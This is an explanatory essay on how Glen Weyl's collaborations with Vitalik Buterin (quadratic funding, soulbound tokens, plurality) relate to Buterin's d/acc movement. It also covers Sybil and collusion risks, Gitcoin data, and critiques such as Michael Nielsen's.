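# Glen Weyl's influence on Vitalik Buterin and the d/acc movement

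## What did Weyl and Buterin build together?

Glen Weyl is an economist at Microsoft Research who designs voting rules, markets and other institutions. Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-Canadian programmer who co-founded Bitcoin Magazine in 2011 and launched Ethereum in 2014, according to the biographical note in his book *Proof of Stake*. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly with no company in charge, and it also runs programs called smart contracts. Both men have since become the chief advocates of broader programmes. Weyl advocates plurality, a social philosophy aimed at helping diverse social groups flourish and cooperate. Buterin advocates d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that defend people without concentrating power; the "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential.

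Weyl and Buterin have written together since 2018, five years before Buterin proposed d/acc. Any estimate of Weyl's influence on d/acc has to start with this joint work, because it is a documented connection rather than one inferred from similar ideas. It doesn't by itself show who influenced whom, though, and some of the ideas in it were Buterin's first.

### A book review and a manifesto

Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner argued in *Radical Markets* (2018) that private property is inherently monopolistic, and that redesigned markets could bring more wealth, equality and cooperation. Their boldest proposal was a self-assessed property tax. Owners would set a value on their property, pay perhaps 2% of it in tax each year, and have to sell to anyone who offered that price. They would have reason to be honest, because a high value would raise their tax and a low one could force them to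 sell for less than they wanted.

Buterin read an advance copy and reviewed it on his blog that April. The review, *On Radical Markets* (2018), is warm and reads as if he had already been thinking along these lines. He expected rules that replace an official's judgment with incentives to work even better on blockchains than in ordinary life, because blockchains have no courts or trusted officials. The developers of Ethereum's naming service, which gives accounts readable names, had considered almost the same tax but rejected it because they worried about scammers. The makers of MyEtherWallet, a widely used wallet, earned little from it and could not have outbid a fraudster for its name. The fraudster could then have used the name to trick users into sending their money to the wrong place.

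He also argued against the book's vision, though he said he loved it. He objected that people value predictability and dislike pricing everything they own. A homeowner who guessed too low might lose the house. Buterin thought software could do much of the pricing, and cited Ethereum wallets, whose developers had automated the choice of transaction fees after a spike in late 2017. He also had reservations about who would carry out the reforms. Posner and Weyl mostly proposed top-down changes to a whole economy, while Buterin was also interested in institutions that small groups could adopt by themselves, such as assurance contracts, in which pledges to a project fall due only if enough other people pledge too.

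Later that year Buterin and Weyl published a manifesto, *Liberation Through Radical Decentralization*. They shared the populist discontent with established authorities but feared the usual response, a retreat from technology, markets and international cooperation. They wanted to use markets and technology to spread power, and to rely on formal rules where societies now rely on authority. They acknowledged that their projects had "developed largely separately" and that each had doubts about the other's near-term plans. Cryptocurrencies were prone to bubbles, and radical new institutions needed slow, incremental trials.

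Ethereum's community fairly clearly wanted better rules from Weyl, who in turn wanted somewhere to try them. When the community voted on changes to the software, the results could be manipulated through fake accounts or reflected the wishes of a few rich coin holders. Weyl had few places to test his rules, and the cryptocurrency world was unusually open to experiments whose failure would do little harm to the rest of society. The enthusiasm was visible to outsiders by December 2018, when the trade news site CoinDesk ran a profile, *Ethereum's New Radical* (2018), whose headline presented Weyl as Ethereum's "next best hope" after Buterin.

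Weyl founded the RadicalxChange Foundation in 2018 to develop the book's ideas. It now describes its cause as plurality, with technology as "a means of cooperating across difference". Buterin helped Weyl conceive the RadicalxChange conference held in Detroit in March 2019, as BreakerMag reported in *Vitalik Buterin Is Embracing a New Role* (2019). Speaking there, he urged blockchain developers to think about new systems for organizing society instead of only building tools for privacy and independence.

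### Quadratic voting and quadratic funding

Quadratic voting, which Weyl had proposed in an early form in 2012, was the idea from his work that mattered most to the collaboration. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting n votes on one issue costs n squared credits, so ten votes cost 100. The cost of each additional vote rises steadily, from 19 credits for the tenth to 39 for the twentieth. Someone who cares twice as much about an issue will therefore buy about twice as many votes, and the tally reflects both how many people hold a view and how strongly they hold it.

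Quadratic voting, however, needs someone to draw up a fixed list of questions. In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), Buterin, Zoë Hitzig (then at Harvard) and Weyl extended the logic of quadratic voting to funding public goods, in a setting where anyone can propose a new project at any time. Public goods are things that many people benefit from whether or not they pay, such as open-source software.

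Private giving supplies too little of such goods because of the free-rider problem. Suppose 100 people would benefit equally from a piece of software. Each person counts only their own benefit from another dollar of funding and ignores what the other 99 would gain. Giving stops when one more dollar is worth just a dollar to each person, although it would still be worth $100 to the group. Taxation with majority voting usually does better, but its results follow the median voter, while the efficient level of funding depends on the average benefit, so a project that matters a great deal to a small community may get nothing.

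Buterin and colleagues proposed a matching rule. If people contribute the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The contributions cover part of this sum and a matching fund covers the rest. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which $9,900 is matching money. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100, with no match. Donations total $100 in both cases, but the first project receives a hundred times more because a hundred separate gifts are a sign that many people benefit.

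This rule can be shown to yield the best level of funding. At that level, the last dollar a project receives is worth one dollar to everyone combined. If it were worth more, the project should grow, and if it were worth less, people would have done better to keep the money. If S is the sum of the square roots of the contributions, the project's funding is F = S². Differentiating shows that a small increase in one person's contribution c raises the funding by S/√c times that increase. A self-interested donor keeps giving until their own benefit from the extra funding equals the cost of the gift, which happens when one more dollar of funding is worth √c/S to them. Across all donors, the numerators sum to S, so the last dollar is worth S/S, or one dollar, in total, as the best level requires.

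In the worked example, each of the 100 small donors adds about $100 to the project for every extra dollar they give, at the margin. Each pays a hundredth of the cost of the additional funding, which is the right price for someone who gets a hundredth of the benefit. The lone donor adds one dollar for each dollar given, as with an ordinary private purchase.

The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the people running the system can identify every participant and tell them apart, and that each participant acts alone and in their own interest. It measures benefits in money and leaves fairness aside, on the premise that society has already distributed basic resources equitably by some other means. Projects neither help nor hinder one another, and each additional dollar a project receives adds a little less benefit than the one before. The model also assumes that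 somebody pays the whole subsidy and that donors ignore their own effect on its cost.

No patron has unlimited money, so the authors also proposed a diluted version. A share α of the funding follows the quadratic formula, and the rest counts donations at face value. With α at one tenth, the hundred $1 donors would bring their project $1,090 instead of $10,000. This version underfunds projects, because donors in a large group stop giving when another dollar would still be worth about $10 to them collectively. The result is still far better than with purely private giving, and because the shortfall is about the same for every project, the limited pot still goes roughly where it does the most good.

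### Fake accounts and cartels

Suppose the lone donor now opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each. The formula treats these as a hundred different people, and the project receives $10,000. If the project is the donor's own, the donor has turned $100 into $10,000 at the matching fund's expense. Diluting the formula only reduces the gain, since at an α of one tenth the donor still receives $1,090. Posing as many people in this way is a Sybil attack, and Buterin and colleagues accepted that without reasonable control over it their system "simply cannot get off the ground". They proposed checking identities, as ordinary elections do to address the same weakness. They also proposed auditing small groups that receive large sums, with fines well above the size of the fraud.

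The manifesto had already raised this difficulty for quadratic voting. Many cryptocurrency users are pseudonymous or anonymous, and a rule that counts people can't work if nobody can tell which accounts belong to different people. Buterin and Weyl suggested that the lack of identities was also harmful in itself, because a system that recognizes only capital may end up serving the wealthy.

Real people can cheat as well, by agreeing to back one another's projects. Self-interest gives some protection against this. In one example from the funding paper, a cartel of 100 members puts in $1,000 each and draws about $1 million under the diluted rule, which its members share equally. A member who quietly contributes nothing saves $1,000 and loses only about $200 of the payout, so the cartel tends to fall apart unless its members can watch and punish each other. That defence fails among people who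 trust one another, and the authors saw an awkward paradox in it. They wanted to encourage communities, yet their formula works properly only if the participants aren't already a close community. (They also considered letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, partly as a check on abuse, an option that later caused a dispute on the funding platform Gitcoin.)

### Soulbound tokens

Four years later Buterin and Weyl returned to this paradox in a paper with Puja Ohlhaver. *Decentralized Society* (2022) proposed that people hold "soulbound tokens", non-transferable digital records of their memberships, credentials and commitments. A university might issue one to each graduate and a conference one to each attendee. Here a central idea came from Buterin, who had written a blog post about it in January 2022, four months before the paper. He took the term from the video game World of Warcraft,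 where players cannot trade "soulbound" items.

The tokens offer a way to spot fake people without a central register, because someone who can easily open a hundred accounts would find it hard to acquire a hundred different histories of study, work and membership. The proposal doesn't require legal names or even limit each person to one account. The people running a vote or funding round would look at the pattern of tokens in each account and could give no weight to apparent duplicates.

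The more original suggestion was to discount agreement among people who are closely linked. Ohlhaver and colleagues argued that quadratic funding could not scale without changes because it rewards any large group that already cooperates. For example, if most citizens of China gave $1 to the same cause, they would absorb the entire matching fund. Under the proposal, people who share many tokens would count as only partly separate. If a hundred accounts were so alike that the formula treated them as one donor, their combined $100 would produce $100 in total funding, not $10,000. Support from people with little in common would keep its full weight. The reasoning applies to honest groups too, since people with the same affiliations are more likely to share a bias or make the same mistake. The discount builds Weyl's idea of plurality into quadratic funding by subsidizing cooperation across social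 differences rather than numbers alone. Ohlhaver and colleagues gave a first formula for it but said that the formula was not optimized and doubtless had vulnerabilities.

People could game the system by choosing which tokens to hold. A dishonest conference could sell proof of attendance, and a voter could avoid tokens that reveal ties to other voters. The authors hoped these temptations would partly offset each other, since people also want tokens to gain influence within their own communities. But they thought it naive to count on this, and called gaming one of the most important subjects for further research.

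Privacy is the harder problem, because anything on a public blockchain is visible to everyone. The authors conceded that simply putting every token there may expose too much. Molly White, a software engineer and critic of the cryptocurrency industry, pressed the point in *Is "acceptably non-dystopian" self-sovereign identity even possible?* (2022). Ethereum already let people send tokens to an account without its owner's consent. White argued that if the owner could never get rid of them, an abuser could permanently attach someone's home address or intimate pictures to their account. An example Buterin had given on a podcast also alarmed her. In it, people would use the system to prove that they had no criminal record, which would work only if the police uploaded everyone's records.

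The paper addressed these concerns mainly with cryptography. The blockchain could store just a short fingerprint of the data, while the token's holder kept the data elsewhere and chose when to reveal it. Holders could then use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything more. A holder could prove, for instance, that they are an adult citizen of Canada and have not yet claimed an account. Buterin made a similar case on the podcast, saying that encryption could hide a token's contents, sender and recipient. These methods largely address the worry about who can read a token, but they leave the question of consent open. Fully resolving it would have meant giving up one of the proposal's aims, because a record of an unpaid loan is useful to lenders only if the borrower can't discard it. Secrecy also makes the discounting scheme harder to apply, since the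 scheme depends on knowing who is connected to whom.

Ohlhaver and colleagues fell back on the argument that their system only had to be "acceptably non-dystopian" and better than alternatives such as surveillance by large internet platforms. White thought this was an awfully low bar. Weyl also defended the tokens a second time, with a demonstration. In *A Plural Decentralized Identity Frontier*, Jain, Erichsen and Weyl (2022) attached a harmless public "scarlet letter" to an address associated with a decentralized identifier, part of a rival approach to digital identity. Their experiment weakens the case for preferring that approach on these grounds, but it does not help people who receive unwanted tokens.

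### Use in Gitcoin Grants

Quadratic funding has been used far more than the scheme for discounting linked donors. Gitcoin Grants, a programme launched in 2019, lets donors direct money to open-source software and other projects, mostly around Ethereum. According to Gitcoin, annual funding grew from $0.7 million in 2019 to $21.4 million in 2022. As of May 2026, it reported more than $60 million in funding for 3,715 projects, from over 230 rounds with 270,000 supporters. These totals include Gitcoin's other funding methods, so they are an upper limit on what it has distributed through quadratic funding.

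The early rounds had the problems that theory would suggest. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, examined Gitcoin's data and found that rounds used up their matching money early, partly because donors spread small gifts over many projects. Pasquini also found that many participants supported each other's projects. That could be collusion, but programmers who know and like each other's work might be expected to do the same, and it is hard to tell the two apart from donation records alone.

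By its October 2025 round, Gitcoin was using quadratic funding alongside five other methods. Gitcoin and its partners provided about $1.8 million for that round. The two quadratic rounds for open-source software had $300,000 in matching money. Their 1,286 donors gave $36,657, an average of $12 per donation, so there was about eight dollars of matching money for each dollar donated.

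## What is d/acc, and which parts of it come from work with Weyl?

Buterin first set out d/acc in his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). By then Gitcoin had been running quadratic funding rounds for nearly five years, and he drew on that experience at one important step in the argument. Most of the essay, though, covers subjects he and Weyl had not worked on together, such as pandemics, computer security and AI.

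### The case for defense

Buterin was responding to a manifesto published the month before, in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets as the means of building it. Buterin shared much of this enthusiasm. He pointed to a chart of life expectancy since 1900, where the dips from both world wars look small next to the overall improvement, and concluded that delaying progress by even a decade would be extremely harmful.

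He disagreed about direction, arguing that the pursuit of profit won't automatically produce the technologies people most need. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Solar panels improved so much because decades of concern about climate change persuaded companies and governments to pay for the research. New technology often repairs the harm older technology caused, but in his view only when people set out to make that happen.

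Buterin also had doubts about effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He sympathized with its complaints about slow drug approvals, but he thought its supporters, in their enthusiasm for military technology, seemed to assume that the United States would always be on the right side. He also disliked plans to control dangerous technology by giving a small group great power. That same month, OpenAI's board had tried and failed to fire the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, without explaining why, and Buterin called the company's governance structure an abject failure.

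Buterin wanted d/acc to reduce risk without relying on a trusted nation or committee. He argued that some technologies make it easier to attack people while others make it easier to protect them, and that developers should speed up the protective ones. The direct benefit is fewer deaths and less wasted wealth. Buterin also argued that freer forms of government do better where defense is easy. Switzerland leaves a great deal of power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he thought its mountains did much to explain its survival. The anarchist societies of Zomia, in the highlands of Southeast Asia, also kept their independence largely thanks to mountains. He saw the open steppes of Eurasia as the opposite case.

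Buterin explained these examples in a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). He argued that where defense is hard, a period of war of all against all is likely, followed eventually by rule by the strongest.

A few favourable cases can't establish a rule like this, and medieval castles are an exception. They were excellent defensive technology, but they also helped lords dominate the people around them. Buterin accepted this point in 2025, when he wrote that he meant defense as in Switzerland, not as in feudalism. A d/acc technology must therefore protect people without giving more power to a central authority. For this reason, he objected to secrecy in biotechnology, even where the product itself protects people.

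### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divided physical defense by scale. On the large scale, he thought resilient infrastructure deserved more attention than anti-missile systems. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from disrupted supply chains rather than the blast and initial radiation, so tools that let people live without long supply chains could save many lives. His example was Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the war with Russia.

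The small-scale threat is disease. Buterin imagined a system that could detect a new pandemic automatically and give people around the world access to open-source vaccines within a month, as a nose spray or inhaled mist. Cleaner indoor air would slow the spread in the meantime. Governments would then have less reason to impose mandates.

Buterin divided digital defense by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. In cyber defense, the attacker is usually obvious, as when someone breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet. His main examples here came from his own field, cryptography. A person could use a zero-knowledge proof to show they are a unique citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are. Quadratic funding also needs this kind of tool to guard against Sybil attacks.

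Info defense covers cases where people disagree about who is at fault, such as disputes over misinformation. Buterin was a fan of Community Notes, which lets users add corrections and context to posts on Twitter (now X). Its algorithm selects notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, rather than the most popular ones.

### What Buterin learned from negative contributions

Buterin also drew on his experience as an adviser to Gitcoin to argue for defensive technology. In Gitcoin's fourth funding round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers, whose work some people valued and others thought harmful. He concluded that quadratic funding was lopsided, because donors could signal that a project was a public good but nobody could signal that it was a public bad. He wrote that, in the extreme, a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war.

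For the fifth round, Buterin proposed negative contributions, an option that he, Hitzig and Weyl had already considered in 2018. Someone could pay $1 to reduce a project's funding, which would leave more for all the others. If an objection subtracts the square root of its amount where a donation would add it, a single $1 objection to a project with a hundred $1 donors would reduce its funding by $199, from $10,000 to $9,801. According to Buterin, "lots of people hated it".

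Buterin saw the reaction as a small instance of a general problem. People find it much harder to respond together to harm than to reward something good, and the attempt is more likely to go badly wrong. Mob justice is the standard example of decentralized governance going wrong, and even very democratic organizations often leave decisions about how to respond to harm to a central board. Sometimes the best answer is tolerance, and he thought this was one of the deep reasons to value freedom. When a harm is too serious to tolerate, defensive technology can reduce it, so that a community has less need to agree on whom to punish. Faster vaccines make it less important to pursue people who spread a disease, and better tools for blocking and filtering give people less to fight over in debates about censorship.

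The essay's main argument draws most clearly on the joint work here, and it concerns something quadratic funding could not do. Buterin drew the lesson from the reaction to his own proposal and did not attribute it to Weyl. He presented the episode as "a related phenomenon" after making his case from geography, and that case doesn't depend on the episode.

The episode is weak evidence for a claim about human nature, since it involved one platform and people may have disliked just this version of the idea. Within days of the essay, Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, published a detailed response, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). He thought Buterin was probably right that people in general abhor those who take things away, but he doubted that this was inevitable. He gave the example of *The Big Short*, which makes heroes of short sellers, who profit when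 share prices fall, though he added that this took a lot of narrative skill.

### Tools for finding agreement

Buterin admitted that he was "shoehorning" some of his examples into the category of defense. Pol.is, for instance, is an online tool that helps communities find points on which otherwise opposed groups agree. It predates Community Notes and uses a similar algorithm. It is meant to help well-meaning people reach a consensus, not to protect them from an attacker. Buterin called promoting such tools "democracy acceleration" and suggested that people could even use them to govern important AI organizations.

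He wanted Ethereum's community to try them first. In 2016 and 2017, the community had gauged opinion on disputed changes partly through Carbonvote, a poll that weighted answers by how much of Ethereum's currency each voter held. A few wealthy holders dominated the results. Buterin wrote that a better version would combine coin holdings with other signs of membership, such as digital records of attending events or belonging to a group of developers.

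This is very close to his work with Weyl. Their 2018 manifesto had raised the same complaint about rich coin holders, and *Decentralized Society*, which they wrote with Ohlhaver, proposed using records of attendance and membership to weight votes. The paper also proposed discounting agreement among closely linked people, which resembles Community Notes in giving more weight to support that crosses social divisions. Buterin did not draw either connection in the essay, and Twitter developed Community Notes independently. The proposal for a better Carbonvote has a stronger link to the joint paper, but it is hard to credit to Weyl because Buterin had written about soulbound tokens before the paper appeared.

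Buterin wrote in 2025 that he had mentioned these tools only "tangentially" in the 2023 essay, and that his positive vision had felt disconnected from the rest of d/acc. He then added a dimension to his chart of defensive technologies, running from "survive" to "thrive", to show that the two belong together. He noted that very similar ideas lie behind Community Notes, which has to work among adversaries, and Pol.is, which suits people who are reasonably willing to cooperate. The part of d/acc closest to Weyl's interests thus became more central after the first essay.

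### Whom Buterin credited

Weyl's name appears once in *My techno-optimism*, near the end, where Buterin explains to eight groups how d/acc fits with what they already believe. He wrote that for a "Pluralist, in the Glen Weyl sense of the term", d/acc can easily include Plurality's emphasis on better technology for democratic coordination. He described d/acc as a subspecies of e/acc, of techno-libertarianism and of solarpunk (an optimistic environmental movement), but he didn't call it a kind of Plurality. He welcomed Weyl's followers without saying that d/acc came from them.

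Weyl is also not among the eight people whom Buterin thanked by name for feedback and review in 2023. They include Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn, who are prominent in the debate about the dangers of AI, and Juan Benet, the founder of the technology company Protocol Labs. By contrast, in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, Buterin (2024) thanked Weyl and Audrey Tang for discussion. Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and is Weyl's co-author on *Plurality*. The 2023 omission therefore suggests that Weyl had little or no hand in that draft, but it does not show what Buterin had absorbed from five years of earlier work.

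Buterin wrote that the core idea of d/acc "has roots in effective altruist literature" under the name of differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks. Buterin told effective altruists that d/acc was a re-branding of differential technology development, and he recommended a 2022 account of the principle by researchers at the University of Oxford. He also drew on James C. Scott's book about Zomia and Sarah Paine's comparison of maritime and continental powers for his claim about geography and freedom. He therefore gave sources outside his work with Weyl for both the "defense" and the "differential" in d/acc.

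### Nielsen's objections

Nielsen liked the essay, partly because Buterin had not tried to fit everything into one total vision. His main practical objection was that Buterin hadn't explained how to make safety profitable. Safety and security are often public goods, which markets undersupply, and Buterin was asking developers to choose protective projects largely because of their values. The makers of Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

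He also thought it would be very tricky to sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. A test based on whether a technology can kill people doesn't work either, because one group can kill another by withholding a vaccine, which doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin had anticipated some of this. He accepted that the categories blur at the edges, as the category of freedom does, but argued that a principle can hold despite such ambiguity. That is a fair answer where the classification is fairly clear, as with air filters, but it is less useful to a funder deciding on an ambiguous project.

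Nielsen also objected to Buterin's heavy reliance on open-source development to keep power dispersed, pointing out that very few people can modify open-source software in practice. His own browser was open source, but he was still stuck with what its makers gave him. He expected that as technology became more important in people's lives, control would pass to those who build it, however benevolent they were.

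Nielsen worried most about what he called recipes for ruin, technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He thought d/acc very sensible if none exist. If some do, as in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called a vulnerable world, defense is a good start but might never catch up, and the only sensible protection may be not to discover the recipes.

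Buterin does not seem to have replied to Nielsen directly, but in 2025 he rejected one response to a vulnerable world, Bostrom's hypothetical scheme in which everyone wears a device that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to check. Buterin argued that the central authorities are often the source of the danger themselves. He was arguing against mass surveillance, whereas Nielsen had raised the possibility that people might need to leave some knowledge undiscovered.

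### Paying for open technology

Buterin said more about Nielsen's question about money in his follow-up essay, where he argued that strong, decentralized funding of public goods is essential to d/acc because minimizing central points of control interferes with many ordinary business models. A firm that publishes its designs, for example, finds it harder to charge for them. In most areas of d/acc, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, the leading projects were still proprietary. He thought this reduced public trust and encouraged rivalry when it was more important to have the technology ready in time.

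The joint work has a direct role here, because Buterin named quadratic funding as part of his own past work on the problem. He said it was meant to fund public goods in as neutral and decentralized a way as possible. He did not name Weyl or Hitzig, and the essay's one explicit reference to Plurality is about the value of brain-computer interfaces. He also repeated a common criticism of quadratic funding, that it quickly becomes a popularity contest in which projects have to put a lot of effort into campaigning, and those that users see directly do better than the obscure software that other programs depend on.

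His newer proposal, deep funding, tries to avoid this. People are bad at judging the overall value of something. In one study, they offered about $80 to save birds whether the number at stake was 2,000 or 200,000. Deep funding therefore has jurors compare two projects by how much each contributed to a particular outcome. The organizers combine the answers into a map of which projects depend on which others. Jurors can consider only a small sample of the comparisons, so anyone may submit an AI model that estimates all of them. The final result is the mix of models that best matches the jurors' answers.

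Deep funding has the same aim as quadratic funding but a different method. It relies on careful judgments by a few jurors, which AI models then extend, rather than on the number of donors. Neither scheme fully answers Nielsen, because both are ways to divide money that someone still has to provide.

### The movement

Some of the funding for d/acc projects predates the name. Balvi, a fund that supports research on Covid and other airborne diseases, and CryptoRelief, which has concentrated on India, both grew out of a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency. Balvi requires the projects it funds to be open source. Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people found companies, has taken a commercial approach with its "def/acc" programme. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, promoted the programme alongside a podcast interview with Buterin. Participants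 received a stipend for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas, and Entrepreneur First got an option to invest $250,000 in each resulting company.

Buterin counts a November 2024 day at Devcon, Ethereum's main conference, as the first significant d/acc event. According to Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day*, he organized it with Vincent Weisser and two others, and its themes ranged from pandemic prevention to decentralized AI. Several people he had thanked in 2023 took part. Besides Weisser, they included Benet, an announced speaker, and Eli Dourado, who joined Buterin and the economist Robin Hanson for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Tang gave a separate keynote on Plurality, *Infinite Diversity in Infinite Combinations* (2024), on Devcon's main stage.

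Weyl's circle had a larger part in the next two events. At the University of California, Berkeley, in March 2025, Rose Bloomin was due to speak straight after Buterin on "A Pluralistic view on the d/acc future", according to cryptoevents.global's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley*. The Foresight Institute's profile *Rose Bloomin* lists her as co-founder and executive director of the Plurality Institute, a nonprofit that supports research and technology for bridging social divides. Microsoft's *News & features* page describes Weyl as the Plurality Institute's founder-chair. The Berkeley programme also had talks on Pol.is and Community Notes. In Taipei later that year, the d/acc Day organizers scheduled Tang directly after Buterin and billed Tang as a co-writer of *Plurality*.

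Neither Tang nor Bloomin was on the programme in Singapore that September or in Buenos Aires in November. In Singapore, d/acc Day covered a mix of open-source AI, health and privacy projects, and included one talk on "public epistemics". In Buenos Aires, secure hardware and privacy took up most of the morning, and the afternoon included one talk on finding common ground at scale and another on lessons from Taiwan. The organizers had also slightly changed their description of the movement. They had listed democracy among its priorities in earlier announcements, but for d/acc Day they listed "democratized access" instead, which could mean only making tools widely available.

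Weyl is not on the published agenda of any of these four events in 2025, or among the speakers Devcon named in advance for 2024. Buterin has kept using the label. In an undated notice, the Japanese cryptocurrency exchange bitbank reported that he had renewed his call for d/acc in an updated plan for Ethereum and AI that included near-term uses such as checking code and coordinating transactions between AI agents.

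## Where do Weyl and Buterin agree and differ on decentralization and markets?

By the time Buterin proposed d/acc, Weyl no longer held quite the views that had brought them together. *Radical Markets* proposed repairing capitalism with better-designed markets. In January 2019, less than a year after Buterin reviewed the book, Weyl published *Why I Am Not A Capitalist*. Other essays in the series explained why he was not a statist, a nationalist, a technocrat or even a "market radical".

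### From markets to groups

Weyl's objection to capitalism was about increasing returns, which occur when doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Social networks, for example, become more useful to everyone else with each new user. Weyl argued that treating networks and large collections of data as private property inevitably leads to monopoly, and that any political philosophy without a comprehensive answer to increasing returns was "dead on arrival".

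Weyl explained the theory in *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022). Economists can prove that markets produce good outcomes if each good benefits only the person who consumes it and combining resources never yields more than using them separately. Those conditions exclude technological innovation, infrastructure and cities, so the proof doesn't apply to much of a modern economy.

Weyl had also come to doubt the assumptions about people in his own designs. Quadratic voting treats voters as self-interested strangers, so it gives too much influence to groups of friends and neighbours, who already care about one another. Weyl credited Buterin with showing in 2019 that giving less weight to the combined support of people with close ties can solve this. So on one of plurality's main technical ideas, the documented influence runs from Buterin to Weyl. Weyl gave most credit for the broader change in his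 outlook to three fellow board members at RadicalxChange: the political theorist Danielle Allen, Audrey Tang and the artist Christopher Kulendran Thomas.

### The case for plurality

Weyl and Tang's *Plurality* (2024) takes its picture of society from the sociologist Georg Simmel. In a small village, people spend most of their lives among the same relatives and neighbours, but in a city, someone may work with one circle and worship with another, and few people belong to all the same circles. Simmel thought this made city dwellers feel like distinct individuals. Weyl concluded that groups matter in themselves and are not "mere vehicles for individual interests", and that institutions should recognize them.

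He also thought that difference was a source of progress. He believed no single theory or meritocratic scheme could find the best way to order society, so he wanted knowledge to develop like an ecosystem, with increasingly specialized fields and people who connect them. He cited research by James Evans and others, which found that scientific innovation generally comes from bringing together fields that had been separate. This research supports his claim about science well, but it is less clear that parliaments work the same way.

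The political argument rests more on statistics. If 10,000 people vote independently, as if each were tossing a coin, most of the votes cancel out and the typical margin is only about 100. A bloc of 100 people who always vote together could therefore often decide the result. The mathematician Lionel Penrose worked out this relationship in 1946 and proposed that delegations should have votes in proportion to the square root of the population they represent. Weyl and Tang applied the same reasoning to groups in general, arguing that 10,000 people who vote as one should count for about 100 votes, and that a group of the same size with looser ties should count for between 100 and 10,000.

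Weyl acknowledged that institutions that represent groups have an uncomfortable history. Corrado Gini, who devised the Gini coefficient to measure inequality, led the design of a system of representation by industry that replaced Italy's parliament under Mussolini. Weyl therefore required that groups be free to change and accountable to their members. He also worried that experts might design seemingly neutral rules to benefit themselves, and that the public might never accept such complicated rules.

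### Against planners and sovereign individuals

*Plurality* presents its programme as an alternative to two others, which Buterin summarized in his August 2024 review of the book. Under "technocracy", AI and a small elite produce great wealth and give everyone a share, but few people have any political say. Weyl and Tang objected that this would hide or erase the social differences that a good society draws on. Under "libertarianism", strong property rights let great founders build things, and people protect themselves mainly by leaving whatever they dislike. Weyl thought people might then fail to coordinate, which would end in conflict.

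Weyl had made a similar complaint about cryptocurrency in 2022. Its most prominent story was about "sovereign individuals" who escape social institutions and deal with each other through a shared ledger. He thought this left out the many communities between a person and the whole network. He preferred the model of the early internet, in which universities and government agencies kept their own networks and agreed on common rules for connecting them. He thought blockchains could be useful for some of this, but he wanted decentralization to mean local control and interdependence "instead of pure redundancy and prevention of attacks".

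This differs considerably from d/acc, which starts with preventing attacks. Weyl also described concerns about centralization as a "soft and flexible" constraint on the design of plural technology. He was responding to the worry that his voting rules would need complete knowledge of people's relationships, and he expected most of them to work without it. Buterin gives concerns about centralization more weight, since for him a technology that increases central control fails the test for d/acc.

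Their ideas of what makes a system decentralized are closer. Weyl pointed out that the number of computers in a network is a poor measure of its security if a virus can spread easily among them. Security then depends on how many independent clusters an attacker would have to compromise. Ethereum's developers have had the same concern about computers that all run the same software.

Weyl also still supports markets. *Plurality* says that its supporters "should not wish markets away", because something has to coordinate people who have little in common, and it prefers "socially aware global markets" to a global government. It keeps the self-assessed tax from *Radical Markets* in a version that lets several people or groups own parts of the same asset. Weyl and Tang also proposed community currencies. For example, two universities might accept each other's meal credits, but students could not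 sell them for ordinary money without the community's consent. Buterin had objected in 2018 that people dislike pricing everything they own, and this proposal deliberately keeps some things out of the general market.

### What Buterin accepted

Buterin thought that he and Weyl had both started with elegant rules for individuals and had come to believe that designs should account for the connections between people. He agreed that no single model explains society. He also came to the book with his own problem, which was that cryptocurrency's founders had wanted independence from politicians and corporations, but long-lived projects such as Ethereum need to govern themselves and pay for shared research. Cryptocurrency's ideology, he wrote, "needs to transcend the ideology that created it".

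The review includes a case in which plurality would improve a d/acc technology. In 2024 Google announced an Android feature that would listen for signs of a scam during phone calls and warn the user, doing all the analysis on the phone. Buterin thought this was exactly the kind of technology he had called for in his d/acc essay. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging service, saw it as a step towards something more oppressive.

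Weyl's preferred alternative was Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans incoming messages and lets people choose which filters to use. If its makers added a filter for some political topic, users could leave it off and keep the scam warnings. Buterin wanted to go further and have an open marketplace of filters from many suppliers. He noted that protective software always involves a political question about what counts as a threat, and he thought plurality could help answer it. This solution works well for scams because each person can choose separately, but it is harder to see how it would work for a threat a whole city has to face together, such as an epidemic.

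Buterin also liked the idea of giving less weight to voters who are closely connected, but he thought they would be hard to identify. If a system judged this from social media posts, people would write posts that made them look independent. He proposed using the votes themselves to measure how closely people are connected. Each pair of voters shares one vote, which they divide among the issues on which they agree. In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie vote yes on an issue, while David and Eve vote no. Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything, so each of their three pairs has only a fraction of a vote to spend on this issue, 11/12 in total. David and Eve agree on nothing else, so their pair spends its whole vote on it, and "no" wins.

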